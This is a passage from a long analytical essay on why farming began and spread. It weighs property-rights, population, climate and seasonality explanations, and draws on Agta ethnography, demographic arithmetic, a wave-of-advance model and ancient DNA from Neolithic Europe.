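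In Southwest Asia, though, some settlements may have had a hundred families, and Bowles and Choi concede that accidents could hardly have shifted a group that large to new rules. They suggest that villagers may have discussed and agreed on the change instead. The concession is large because most of their evidence comes from that region. It also means that people at Abu Hureyra could have deliberately chosen a rule about who owned what, with no idea what their descendants' health or numbers would be.

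In the table, everyone gets 1.0 when all share and 0.6 when all own, because owners still fight over some of the food. More generally, sharing gives *v* and owning gives *v* − *cm*, so universal ownership is never better on average, even before crops lower the yield. This would make the transition a welfare trap, in which each person's best response leads to a worse result for all. But the model fixes how much each person produces, so it leaves out any tendency to work less when others will eat what they produce.

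Two observations support the idea that property rights, rather than ignorance of plants, held farming back. Among 870 small-scale societies described by ethnographers, 23% got no more than 15% of their food from farming and another 23% got at least 85% from it. Only 21% got between 35 and 65%, compared with the 30% expected from an even spread. If people simply divided their time according to the returns from farming and foraging, more societies should be in this middle range. The second observation is that Australians were still foragers when Europeans arrived, although large areas of Australia suited crops grown in nearby New Guinea.

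Bowles and Choi have an explanation for every outcome. When people owned things and farmed, they say property made farming possible. When people in California owned boats, stores and bead money but did not farm, they say foraging was too good to give up. When people planted and then stopped, they say property had not taken hold. They have also changed their minds about which came first. In 2002 they thought farming led to property, in 2013 that the two evolved together, and by 2019 that property usually came first. They may have been learning from better evidence, but their account would be more convincing if it ruled out more outcomes.

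There is stronger evidence against the idea that rulers forced people to farm. The first states appeared thousands of years after farming began, and neither the graves nor the houses at Abu Hureyra show signs of a political hierarchy.

### Population, climate and the lean season

The older explanation is that foragers ran out of food. Mark Cohen, who later co-edited the volume on ancient skeletons that Diamond drew on, argued in 1977 that growing populations pushed people into farming. *Spread of the cycles* explains that as foragers become more numerous, each extra hour of foraging brings in less food, while the food from an hour of farming stays about the same if there is spare land. Above some population density, people get more food by spending some of their time farming.

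Bowles and Choi object that, judging by burials, the population of the Levant was stable or falling for almost eight centuries before farming began. They rely on the proportion of young people in cemeteries, which is a useful guide to population growth even though, as at Dickson Mounds, it is a poor guide to life expectancy. Particular sites could still have become crowded while the regional population fell. Gregory Dow, Clyde Reed and Nancy Olewiler argued in 2009 that a worsening climate concentrated people in the best places, where some then found it worthwhile to plant. Bowles and Choi doubt the dating but accept that people could have crowded into good sites for other reasons.

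Food can also run short when large game disappears. Kumagai (2024), in *Overkill, Extinction, and the Neolithic Revolution*, estimated how much animal weight each region lost when large mammals died out, and found that farming was more likely to begin where the loss was greater. Climate could have caused both the extinctions and the start of farming, so he also predicted extinctions from the animals' legs and digestive systems, which affect how easily hunters catch them, and still found the link. However, scarcity of game cannot be enough to start farming, because Australia lost most of its largest animals tens of thousands of years ago and its people remained foragers.

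Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible during the Ice Age and, in the long run, compulsory afterwards. Ice Age climates swung too sharply within a lifetime for anyone to depend on a few crops, and plants grew poorly in air with little carbon dioxide. Both conditions changed after about 11,700 years ago, according to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, and groups that got more food from plants could then outgrow others. This is the best explanation of why farming began on several continents within a few thousand years, after at least 200,000 years without it, but it does not explain why farming began in only a dozen places. The pressure to farm also seems to have been weak at first, since, according to the same article, early farming populations in the Fertile Crescent grew at close to the same rate as foragers in western North America.

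In 2024, the economist Andrea Matranga proposed a different role for climate. The seasons became more extreme at the end of the Ice Age, so the same place had plenty of food for part of the year and little for the rest. Foragers could follow the food or settle down and store it. Matranga argues that people who settled accepted a poorer diet on average in exchange for enough to eat in the lean season, and that farming followed from settled life.

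Accepting less food on average for a steadier supply can be sensible. In Bowles's Kenyan data, the benefit of resources is nearly logarithmic, so each extra unit matters less the more a woman has. If the same holds between seasons, a forager who eats 3,000 calories a day for half the year and 1,000 for the other half is as well off as someone who eats 1,732 every day. She should therefore accept a steady 1,800, although it is 10% below her average of 2,000. If the seasons are milder and she eats 2,300 and 1,700, the equivalent steady diet is 1,977, so she should refuse 1,800.

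It is less clear that a steadier food supply can outweigh a disadvantage as large as the one Bowles estimated. A steady diet with 40% less food than a seasonal diet's average would be worth accepting only if the lean season provided no more than about a ninth as much food as the good one. But Bowles estimated calories per hour of work, and farmers could get more calories per day by working longer. Storage protects better against lean seasons than against failed harvests, and farmers were more exposed to failed harvests because they depended on fewer foods. Whether settling reduced the risk of hunger therefore depends on whether lean seasons or failed harvests killed more people.

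Archaeologists could tell these explanations apart using well-dated sites from the centuries just before cultivation. If property came first, household stores and clearly separate houses should appear before planting, in villages with plenty of wild food. If population pressure or the loss of game came first, people should have shifted to smaller animals and to seeds that take a lot of work to process. If Matranga is right, people should have settled and stored food first where the seasons changed most, and the bones of early farmers should be shorter but carry fewer marks of repeated hunger. Dickson Mounds is a poor test of why farming began, because its villagers adopted a crop that others had domesticated.

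The explanations are also compatible. Bowles and Choi's explanation depends on the calmer climate allowing people to settle. A harsher lean season would have given those people another reason to store food, which makes property more important.

### How slowly the cereals changed

A few wild wheat and barley plants have a mutation that keeps the ripe grain on the ear. These mutants do badly in the wild, but someone who cuts ripe ears gets more grain from each of them than from an ordinary plant that has already shed some. If that person sows part of the harvest each year, the mutants' share of the field increases.

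In 1990 Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies used harvesting experiments with wild cereals to estimate how quickly mutant plants that keep their ripe grain could become the main type in a crop. They estimated between a few decades and two centuries. Simple arithmetic gives a similar range. If one plant in a million is a mutant and half the ordinary grain falls before the harvest is brought home, the ratio of mutants to ordinary plants doubles every year, and mutants make up half the crop after 20 harvests. If only a tenth of the ordinary grain falls, it takes about 130 harvests.

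In the Fertile Crescent, domestic cereals took thousands of years to become dominant. Many archaeologists now think that people there were cultivating cereals while the plants still looked wild, according to *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation*. The evidence includes grains that get larger over time and the remains of weeds that may have grown in fields. The weed evidence is open to dispute, but if the weeds did grow in fields, farming began long before domestication is visible in the plants. If domestic mutants took 3,000 harvests to reach half the crop, their advantage averaged less than half a percent a year. At that rate, they would still have been about 1% of the field after 2,000 harvests.

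Farmers can easily weaken the mutants' advantage without meaning to. They may harvest before the grain is fully ripe, replace a failed crop with seed from wild stands, or beat the ears over a basket, which collects loose grain and leaves the mutants' grain on the stalk. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* concludes that foragers there used sickles only as a minor method alongside others, perhaps including beating. If early farmers kept such habits, we should expect domestication to have been slow.

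*The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes the change as a series of steps, each giving people slightly more control over their plants. This is hard to reconcile with Bowles and Choi's model, in which one set of rules suddenly replaces another, and Bowles and Choi admit that the model is ill equipped to study a drawn-out transition. A long period of combining farming with foraging fits more easily with the idea that each household added a little planting when its least productive foraging yielded less.

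Three thousand years is about 120 generations. Hardly anyone in that time would have had to choose between foraging and farming, because most people grew up with a mixture and adjusted it. They decided whether to clear another plot or store another basket, and Bowles's low average for farming is compatible with most of those decisions being right. So farming could have left the average person worse off, and been a mistake in Diamond's sense, without being a mistake that any individual made.

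The slow pace may also have kept people from being trapped at first. In the Malthusian example, going back to foraging was a catastrophe because the population had quadrupled. A population that grows by a twentieth of a percent a year takes about 2,800 years to quadruple, so if growth was that slow, for many generations early farmers could have gone back without mass starvation. Some groups did abandon cultivation, and those who kept it up may have found it tolerable, or at least no worse than the foraging still open to them.

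## The Agta of the Philippines, foragers who take up farming today

Anthropologists can't observe the first farmers, but they can observe foragers making a similar choice today. The Agta live along the coast and rivers of northeastern Luzon, in the Philippines. They mostly fish, and they also hunt, gather and work in their neighbours' rice fields. The 1,000 or so Agta in the municipality of Palanan spend about three quarters of their subsistence time foraging and the rest on farm work and wage labour, according to *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children*. The mix varies widely between camps, so researchers can compare camps of the same people. This is better than the usual comparison between whole peoples, who differ in much besides farming.

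### Hours of work and leisure

Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019), in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta*, made 10,706 observations of 359 people, including 71 men and 71 women, in ten Palanan camps. Four times a day they noted what everyone in the camp was doing, asked about anyone who was away, and checked the answer later. They sorted the activities into work outside the camp, domestic chores, childcare and leisure. In some camps all the outside work was foraging. In others, up to 80% of it was other work, mostly labour in rice fields but also jobs such as collecting rattan to sell.

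On the line that Dyble and colleagues fitted through the ten camps, as farm work rises from zero to 80%, the share of daylight that adults spend at leisure falls by 15 percentage points and the share they spend on outside work rises by 13. If there are 12 hours of daylight, 13 points is about 11 hours a week, close to the difference of around ten hours given in the University of Cambridge's *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* (2019).

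Women account for most of the drop in leisure. Their leisure falls by 22 points, or nearly 19 hours a week, while men's falls by 7, which could easily be due to chance. Seed Daily reports that women in the communities most involved in farming had half the leisure of women in those that only foraged. It also says farm work drew women away from domestic activities, but time spent on chores barely differed between camps, so most of the extra hours of work must have come out of leisure. Adults spent 72% of their leisure close to at least one other adult, so women probably lost time with others as well as rest.

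Dyble and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the extra work falls on women. Women may be able to replace men more easily in a rice field than on a hunt, because hunting takes years to learn. Customs about how men and women divide work may not cover the new work. Men may also have had no more rest to give up, since they already spent 41% of daylight working outside the camp, compared with 17% for women.

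The estimate is rough because it rests on only ten camps. The 95% confidence interval for lost leisure runs from about 2 to 28 points. How much farm work a camp does depends mainly on whether it is near farms and its people want the work, so camps that do more may differ in other ways too. All the observations come from March to August, when calm rivers make fishing easy and rice farms need labour. Few Agta own rice fields. They plant and harvest for other people, so they are more like hired hands than like the first farmers, who ate what they grew.

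### More births and more deaths

Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, looked for a benefit that could explain why farming spread even though it reduced people's leisure. They tested the blood of 345 Agta and compared the birth histories of mothers who differed in how settled they were and how much they farmed. People in large camps who seldom moved were 2.8 times as likely to have a raised count of the white blood cells that fight viruses. People in permanent camps had more intestinal worms, and the child death rate there was 63% higher than in temporary camps. Yet settled mothers had more births at any given age and more surviving children, as did mothers who took part in cultivation.

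The size of the gain is less clear than its direction. *Demography of grandmothering* gives 7.7 births for settled women and 6.6 for mobile ones, but it also gives 7.7 for all women together, so one of these numbers is probably a mistake. The birth figures also can't simply be multiplied by survival rates. The anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan estimated in 2007 that 43% of forager children die before the age of 15. If that held for mobile Agta and the risk were 63% higher in permanent camps, 70% of children there would die before 15, leaving settled mothers with 2.3 surviving children and mobile mothers with 3.8. Page and colleagues found that settled mothers had more surviving children, so the 63% cannot simply be applied to the whole of childhood.

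Settled Agta got more medical treatment but were not healthier. Members of the same team asked 415 Agta about their symptoms over the previous two weeks. People near towns, and in camps with permanent buildings, got treatment for more of their illnesses. But people whom the researchers never saw move camp had about three times the odds of a gut infection. (About 85% of those asked reported gut symptoms, so three times the odds might mean a rise from 75% to 90%, not a tripling of cases.) Camps with a water pump did much worse than camps that used a mountain stream. Part of this pattern may exist because sick people settle to be near a hospital, but that would not explain why camps with pumps did worse.

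Among the Agta, extra illness is associated with settling, and extra births with both settling and farming. According to Bowles and Choi, people in the Fertile Crescent settled before they planted crops, so some of the harm and population growth that we attribute to farming may have begun in villages of foragers.

The Agta did not settle entirely by choice, either. Officials and missionaries have pressed them to become settled farmers since Spanish colonial times, partly because they believed this would improve the Agta's health.

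### Health versus fitness

In evolutionary biology, fitness means success in leaving descendants, and it can rise while health falls. The bioarchaeologist Patricia Lambert used this contrast in her 2009 article, *Health versus Fitness*, to explain how farming could spread among people it made sicker.

A small advantage in surviving children can be enough for a settled group to overtake a mobile one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mobile mothers have 6 births and half the children survive to adulthood, while settled mothers have 8 births and 42% survive. Mobile mothers raise 3.0 children and settled mothers raise 3.36, which is 12% more. Over 20 generations, or five to six centuries, that advantage would multiply the ratio of settled to mobile people by 1.12 to the power of 20, or about 9.6. A settled group that began as a tenth of the population would then be just over half of it.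 Neither group could keep growing by 50% or more a generation for that long, but if famine or disease later killed the same proportion of each, the ratio between them would not change.

Over the same period, each settled mother loses 4.64 children on average, against 3.0 for each mobile mother. In this example, the settled population can still outgrow the mobile one even if nobody prefers settled life or notices the difference in numbers, as long as the children of settled mothers stay settled. The advantage shrinks if they move back to mobile camps, as Agta families can, and disappears if child deaths rise too far. With 8 births, survival has to stay above 37.5% for settled mothers to have more surviving children than mobile mothers, so a rise of a quarter in the risk of death, from 50% to 62.5%, cancels the gain.

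This is a clear case of competitive selection, and it fits the definition of a welfare trap if welfare means health, leisure and each child's chance of survival. Some parents may want a large family enough to accept losses in all three. Page and colleagues' data do not show whether settled Agta mothers consider having more surviving children worth the additional child deaths.

The bodily mechanism may be the one that Parkinson and colleagues favour for Italy, in which infection and childbearing took energy away from growth. In *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, Wells and Stock (2020) develop this into a general theory, adding that farmers' bodies used less energy for maintenance, although farming supplied more energy overall. The theory is hard to disprove because almost any combination of stature, disease and fertility can be explained afterwards as a new division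 of energy. Measuring how much energy settled and mobile mothers take in and use would be a fairer test.

How far the Agta result generalises is also uncertain. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (Page, Ringen and colleagues, 2024) pooled records of 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. As groups, foragers did not have fewer children than farmers. The estimates were 4.6 births per woman for foragers, 5.6 for people who garden without permanent fields and 4.1 for intensive farmers, with wide overlap. But within societies, women who farmed more did have more children. A woman one standard deviation above the average in the proportion of her activities devoted to farming had about 0.33 more births. Schooling and wage work lower fertility, and most societies today have at least one of them, which may hide some of the effect. That is still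 much less than the two extra births in the example above.

### The rise in births in ancient cemeteries

Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel, the French demographer who did most to establish the idea of a Neolithic demographic transition, estimated that women had two more births each after the shift to farming. In *When the World's Population Took Off* (2011), he argued that births rose sharply when people took up farming and that deaths later rose to match. His evidence was the share of people under 20 among cemetery skeletons aged five or over. He left out younger children because their bones decay easily and people often buried infants elsewhere. In many regions, this share jumps when farming arrives.

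As in the invented village of River, a high proportion of young skeletons is mainly a sign of population growth. Suppose that a fifth of the people who reach age five die at about 12 and the rest at about 45. If the population stays the same size, the young make up 20% of burials of people over five. If it grows by 1% a year and survival rates stay the same, they make up 26%.

However, a rise from 20% to 26% in the risk of dying young would leave the same evidence in a cemetery. Bocquet-Appel's reading depends on births having changed more than deaths did. Settlement remains support this, since they become denser at about the same time, and sites of every kind become more common in many regions soon after farming begins. Rising deaths alone could not cause that increase.

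Growth of 1% a year would multiply a population 21,000 times in a thousand years, which is about how long the transition took on average. So either the fast growth lasted only a few generations in any one place, or deaths soon caught up with births. The case for the second half of the transition, the rise in deaths, rests mainly on this arithmetic and less on evidence from bones. Researchers usually blame the extra deaths on crowding, foul water and diseases caught from animals, and earlier weaning may have contributed.

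The order of events matters to the dispute between DeLong and Diamond. If births rose centuries before deaths did, the early generations had the bonanza that DeLong describes. Among the Agta, higher fertility and higher child mortality appear together in the same camps, which looks more like Diamond's account. But the Agta are settling beside market towns where the infections of a large population already circulate. In the survey of symptoms, gut infections were less common farther from town. The first villages had no such neighbours, so crowd diseases may have taken much longer to reach them.

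### How comfortable foragers were

Diamond's claim that farming was a mistake depends on foragers having had something worth losing. The strongest version of this view is Sahlins's "original affluent society", in which people want little and can get it in two to four hours of work a day. Sahlins relied partly on the anthropologist Richard Lee, who followed a camp of !Kung, a Bushman people of the Kalahari, for four weeks in 1964. The 12 to 19 hours a week that Diamond quotes also comes from Lee's figures. Sahlins's other main evidence came from Australian camps that researchers observed for two weeks or less.

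Those hours cover only getting food. Lee later added the time spent making tools, cooking, fetching wood and doing other chores, which brought the total to about 42 hours a week. Converting the Agta figures to hours, assuming 12 hours of daylight, allows a rough comparison.

| Hours a week | !Kung men | !Kung women | Agta men | Agta women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting food, or other work outside the camp | 21.6 | 12.6 | 34.5 | 14.5 |
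| Chores and toolmaking | 22.9 | 27.5 | 17.0 | 23.3 |
| Total without childcare | 44.5 | 40.1 | 51.5 | 37.8 |
| Childcare | not counted | not counted | 4.1 | 16.4 |

The Agta columns average all ten camps, including those that do a lot of farm work, and the two studies separated chores from other work differently. Even so, a forager's week looks much like a modern working week once it includes chores. Other foragers worked longer. Ache men in Paraguay spent about seven hours a day getting and preparing food when they were living off the forest.

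Counting chores as work weakens Sahlins's argument more than it weakens the case against farming. Farmers also cook and fetch wood, and on Bowles's figures they spend far more time grinding grain. Dyble and colleagues compared leisure, the time left after all work, and the foraging camps still had more of it. I would drop the idea that foragers lived a life of ease but keep the idea that farming usually made the working week longer.

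Leisure also has to be weighed against the risk of early death. Gurven and Kaplan estimate that only 57% of forager children reached 15 and 64% of those reached 45, so about 36% of all children born lived to 45. Those who survived to adulthood could grow old. The most common age of death among adults was around 72, contrary to the popular belief that foragers were elderly at 35. Survival was similar among people who combined foraging with gardening, so gardening, at least, does not seem to have shortened lives. In those societies 64% of children reached 15 and 61% of those reached 45, or about 39% of all children born.

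The estimates of violence are much further apart. In 2009, Bowles used archaeological sites and records of living peoples to estimate that war caused an average of about 14% of adult deaths among foragers. In 2013, the anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg reviewed records of 21 mobile foraging societies and found 148 killings. Most arose from personal quarrels, and nearly half of all the killings were among the Tiwi of northern Australia. In Japan, Hisashi Nakao and colleagues found injuries from violence on fewer than 2% of the skeletons of prehistoric foragers.

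Researchers disagree partly about what to count. Raids by foragers who have lived near farmers or colonists for generations may be unlike any violence before farming. Excavated massacres are more likely to be published than cemeteries with no signs of violence, and skeletons show only the wounds that reached bone. An average over such different groups is a poor guide to a typical band. Lee's !Kung had a reputation for gentleness, but there were 22 killings among them between 1920 and 1955. That is about 29 per 100,000 people a year, several times the rate in the United States today. Lee thought the killings stopped because an outside court had begun to settle disputes. If he was right, the peace that later observers saw depended on the court, and the foragers had not had it on their own.

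### How far living foragers can stand in for ancient ones

Living foragers mostly live in the deserts and deep forests that farmers did not want, whereas ancient foragers also had river valleys and rich coasts. This difference alone should make ancient foraging look worse than it was if we judge it by the working hours and death rates of living foragers. The Agta do not live in a desert, but their neighbours also fish and log in their territory. Part of that territory has been a protected park since 1997, which has probably slowed the overuse of its resources but not stopped it, according to *Mobility and Sedentarization among the Philippine Agta*.

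However, some of the leisure in the foraging camps depends on trade with farmers. The Agta sell or swap about half their fish and meat by weight, mostly for rice. A kilogram of fish has about 1,000 calories and can be swapped for about a kilogram of rice, which has 3,500. Someone who catches a kilogram of fish, eats half and swaps the rest therefore gets 2,250 calories instead of 1,000. Without farmers nearby, that person would have to catch more than twice as much fish or spend time digging wild yams to get the same energy.

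Dyble and colleagues add that irrigated rice is probably much more productive than early farming was. That makes Agta farming look better than the first farming, just as trade makes Agta foraging look better than ancient foraging. It is not obvious which distortion is larger, so there is no good reason to assume that the first farmers at Abu Hureyra also worked ten extra hours a week.

The difference in births and illness between settled and mobile camps is easier to apply to the Neolithic, because crowding, dirty water and the need to carry infants when the camp moves have the same effects in any century. But the Agta evidence cannot show how large the effect was in the Neolithic, or whether settled mothers always had more surviving children. In the example of 6 and 8 births, a modest change in child deaths was enough to turn the settled mothers' advantage into a loss, and the same may have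 happened in some early villages.

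## How farmers spread across Europe

Farming reached Europe's foragers already developed, brought by newcomers who grew wheat and barley and kept sheep, goats and cattle. Archaeologists have dated hundreds of early farming sites across the continent, and geneticists have analyzed DNA from the remains of hundreds of its ancient inhabitants. Europe is therefore the best-documented case of competitive selection, in which a practice spreads because its users outgrow or displace everyone else.

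For decades archaeologists argued over whether farming spread because farmers' children moved on and cleared new land (demic diffusion) or because foragers stayed where they were and learned to farm from their neighbours (cultural diffusion). The answer affects how we judge the transition, because foragers who copied farmers presumably saw some advantage in farming, while those who lost their land to farmers may have gained nothing.

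### The wave of advance

In 1971 the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luigi Cavalli-Sforza used the dates of 53 early farming sites to estimate how fast farming spread, according to *Go West, Early Man* (2005). They plotted each site's age against its distance from a likely origin in the Near East and got a speed of about 1 km a year. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) repeated the analysis with 735 sites and estimated 0.6 to 1.3 km a year.

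Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza's "wave of advance" model explains why the speed should be roughly constant. Let N be the number of farmers per square kilometre, K the largest number the land can feed, *a* the growth rate when there is land to spare, and D mobility. Along a line, the model is

∂N/∂t = *a*N(1 − N/K) + D ∂²N/∂x²

The term with *a* describes population growth, which slows as the land fills, and the term with D describes people moving from crowded places to emptier ones. D is the average squared distance people move in a generation, divided by four times the length of the generation. A value of 15.4 square km a year, with 25-year generations, means people typically settled about 39 km from where their parents did.

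Well ahead of the front there are so few farmers that N/K is close to zero and can be dropped. Suppose that the density there falls off exponentially with distance and the whole pattern moves at speed *v*, so that N = e^(−*s*(x − *v*t)), where *s* is the steepness of the edge. Substituting this into the equation gives *sv* = *a* + D*s*², or *v* = *a*/*s* + D*s*. The smallest possible speed occurs when *s* = √(*a*/D), and it is

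*v* = 2√(*a*D)

A population that starts in one place eventually spreads at this speed. The same speed is also a good approximation for spread across a two-dimensional map, as long as the front curves gently, according to *Inference for population dynamics in the Neolithic period* (2013).

With growth of 0.032 a year and mobility of 15.4, the formula gives 1.4 km a year, which is too fast. Fort and Méndez (1999), in *Time-Delayed Theory of the Neolithic Transition in Europe*, traced the excess to the equation's assumption that children start dispersing at birth, when in reality they stay with their parents until they grow up. A delay of T years between one generation's move and the next divides the speed by 1 + *a*T/2. For a delay of 25 years, this divisor is 1.4, which lowers the speed to 1.0 km a year, close to the archaeological rate.

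The growth and mobility figures come from much later peoples, so the table shows how the results change with the growth rate while D stays at 15.4.

| Growth at the front | Children per woman who go on to have families | Speed without delay (km a year) | Speed with delay (km a year) | Time to cover 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% a year | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 17,000 years |
| 1% a year | 2.6 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 4,300 years |
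| 3.2% a year | 4.5 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 3,000 years |

Growth of 3.2% is very fast, but the speed of the front depends mainly on the square root of growth. Cutting growth by two thirds slows the front by only 30%, leaving it within Pinhasi and colleagues' range. The match with the archaeology is therefore weak evidence for the exact growth rate, though it does rule out very slow growth. Farmers whose numbers grew by 0.05% a year would not have reached the Atlantic even now. The farmers who entered Europe must have multiplied much faster, helped by spare land and perhaps by the higher fertility that anthropologists find among settled Agta today.

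In the formula, the speed of the farmers' advance doesn't depend on K, the population the land can support, or on health or leisure. So the early farmers of central Europe, though shorter than the Danube foragers, could advance as long as enough of their children survived to start farms. At 3.2% annual growth, a district would fill from a tenth to nine tenths of its capacity in roughly 140 years, so local foragers would have had five or six generations in which to join the farmers, move away or resist.

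The real advance was much less smooth than in the model. The first farmers of central Europe belonged to the Linearbandkeramik (LBK) culture, named for the lines on its pots. It began in western Hungary and Slovakia between 5500 and 5400 BCE, and its farmers reached the southern Netherlands, nearly 1,000 km away, at about the same time. Even if this spread took two centuries, it averaged about 5 km a year. The front later stopped for more than a thousand years before it entered Denmark.

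Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, simulated farmers' spread from Anatolia to central Europe and compared the results with 67 ancient genomes. The simulations fit best when about 2% of farmers' moves were long jumps, averaging about 800 km. About 4% of the simulations with such jumps put farmers and foragers in the right places at the right times, compared with only 0.03% of those without.

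### What ancient DNA showed

Before many ancient genomes were available, researchers tried to infer how farming spread from how fast it spread. If births and migration can explain only part of the observed speed, imitation may explain the rest. One estimate, quoted in *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition*, attributed about 60% of Europe's transition to the movement of people and 40% to culture. Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*, mapped the speed across about 900 sites and concluded that the spread was cultural in northern Europe and the Alps but involved migration in the Balkans and central Europe.

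LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, showed why this method is unreliable. In their simulations, changing the rate at which foragers learned to farm hardly altered the speed of the front, unless the rate was implausibly high, but it had a large effect on ancestry. Geneticists can estimate ancestry by comparing a skeleton's DNA with that of reference groups, such as early farmers from western Anatolia and foragers from western Europe.

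Childebayeva, Rohrlach and colleagues (2022, *Population Genetics and Signatures of Selection in Early Neolithic European Farmers*) analysed 32 people from an LBK cemetery of about 5300 to 4800 BCE at Derenburg in central Germany. On average, their ancestry was about 93% Anatolian and 7% forager. From the lengths of the forager DNA segments, the researchers dated the mixing to about 24 generations earlier, when these farmers' ancestors probably still lived in southeastern Europe. They detected almost no ancestry from the foragers of central Germany.

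An Anatolian share of 93% allows for very little mixing with local foragers. If farmers had travelled from Anatolia to Germany in 20 steps of 100 km, and foragers had made up 3% of each new community, the Anatolian share would have fallen to 0.97 to the power of 20, or 54%. It would have stayed at 93% only if foragers made up about one person in 280 at each step. Foragers who joined early had a large effect because their descendants multiplied along with everyone else's. If 100 settlers take in ten foragers and everyone has the same number of children, the district remains 9% forager however large its population grows. If ten foragers join once there are 2,000 farmers, their share is half a percent. The DNA therefore rules out much recruitment while there were few farmers, but it is a poor guide to how many foragers joined later.

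LaPolice and colleagues fitted their model to 618 ancient individuals and reached a similar conclusion. Fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any year, and people nearly always had children within their own group. In a simpler version of the model, a forager surrounded by farmers had to have at most about a one in ten chance of taking up farming in each generation. The genetic data don't show whether foragers did not want to farm or farmers would not accept them.

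Farmers mixed more with foragers later. *Admixture as a source for HLA variation in Neolithic European farming communities* reports 70 to 100% Anatolian ancestry in 49 early farmers from Germany, but an average of 35% forager ancestry in 76 later ones. The simulation by Tsoupas and colleagues also fits best if mixing rose locally for about 70 generations after farmers arrived, although that estimate is very imprecise. Some foragers must have survived nearby all that time. In central Poland, people with no farmer ancestry were still living near farmers in 4300 BCE, according to *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland*.

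### Denmark

The fullest record of a single region comes from *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024), which covers genomes from 100 skeletons spanning 7,300 years. Danish foragers stayed genetically much the same from about 10,500 to 5,900 years ago, although their tools changed several times. Then people of largely Anatolian descent arrived. Diets switched abruptly from seafood to food from crops and livestock, and pollen from a lake on Zealand shows that people cleared the old forest.

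The farmers who moved into Denmark had 10 to 35% forager ancestry, more than most early farmers in Europe, but they had acquired most of it before they arrived. Only some farmers in Denmark had ancestry from Danish foragers, mostly from about 5,400 years ago onwards, and it made up less than about 10% of their ancestry. Fort's inference that northern Europe's transition to farming was cultural therefore does not hold for Denmark.

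Dragsholm Man, who died between about 5,950 and 5,660 years ago, had forager ancestry but adopted a farmer's way of life, with a farmer's diet and grave goods. Allentoft and colleagues do not know what happened to the rest of the foragers, but suggest that some survived in small pockets for a time.

Researchers also don't know why farming took a thousand years longer to reach Denmark than central Europe. The Danish coast was rich in food and may have supported many foragers, who may also have been used to fighting. *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions* reports that the spread of farming had already slowed as it approached the North Sea, and links the slowdown to dense forager populations. If this is right, foragers could delay farmers where they were numerous, but in Denmark farmers eventually replaced them anyway.

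The farmers' success in Denmark was also temporary. Their ancestry had been dominant for fewer than 50 generations when people with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea began to replace them about 4,600 years ago. Later Danes had 60 to 85% steppe ancestry.

### The massacre sites

Late in the LBK period, around 5000 BCE, attackers killed 34 men, women and children at Talheim in southwest Germany and threw the bodies into a pit. Christian Meyer and colleagues (2015) described a similar grave with at least 26 people at Schöneck-Kilianstädten, near Frankfurt. The attackers had broken the shins of many victims, and the near absence of young women suggests that they took captives. *Early Neolithic executions indicated by clustered cranial trauma in the mass grave* reports that the victims at Halberstadt in central Germany were almost all adult men from elsewhere, and that their killers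 struck them on the back of the head. *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees* (Alt, Tejedor Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) describes another killing of farmers, at Els Trocs in Spain.

These graves show that farming communities suffered organised violence, but the dead at Talheim and Schöneck-Kilianstädten were farmers, and no remains of their killers were found there. The wounds at Talheim match the stone adzes that LBK farmers used, so many archaeologists suspect that the attackers came from a rival village. But foragers could also have acquired farmers' tools. Foragers in Denmark had axes of a kind made by farming societies south of the Baltic.

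The timing makes conflict among farmers the more likely explanation. LBK settlers had arrived about four or five centuries before the killings, which in the model is long enough for good land to become scarce. But foragers still lived in parts of central Europe at the time, and some could have raided villages. The dead men at Halberstadt may have been captured raiders or prisoners from another village.

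The graves also can't settle how farmers treated foragers when farmers first arrived. Evidence of violence in ordinary LBK burials is rare, according to *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe*. But farmers used permanent cemeteries, and foragers who died in a skirmish in the woods would leave little for archaeologists to find. Simulations by Tsoupas and colleagues suggest that competition between the groups was limited, but the simulations assumed full competition south of latitude 43.2°, and the team estimated its strength only further north. Competition in the simulations also means crowding for food and space, so weak competition does not rule out killing.

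### Where foragers stayed

Forager ancestry survived much better in some parts of Europe than in others. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*, a study of 317 genomes, found that farmers replaced most of the local ancestry west of a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic, but that no such shift occurred east of it. In the Baltic region, farming came late and gradually, with little or no genetic contribution from farmers, according to *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*.

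On the Baltic island of Gotland, farmers and foragers who fished and hunted seals lived side by side from about 3300 to 2800 BCE. *Ancestry, admixture, and pathogens in contemporaneous Neolithic farmers and foragers* (Fraser, Sanchez-Quinto and colleagues, 2026) compared six people from a farmers' stone tomb with 19 from the foragers' burial grounds. The two groups had different ancestry, and most of the mixing between them had happened before they shared the island. After about 2700 BCE only the foragers' culture remained. Plague may have contributed to this outcome, though both groups carried it. Gotland shows that farming could give way to foraging where the sea was productive and the farming community was small and isolated.

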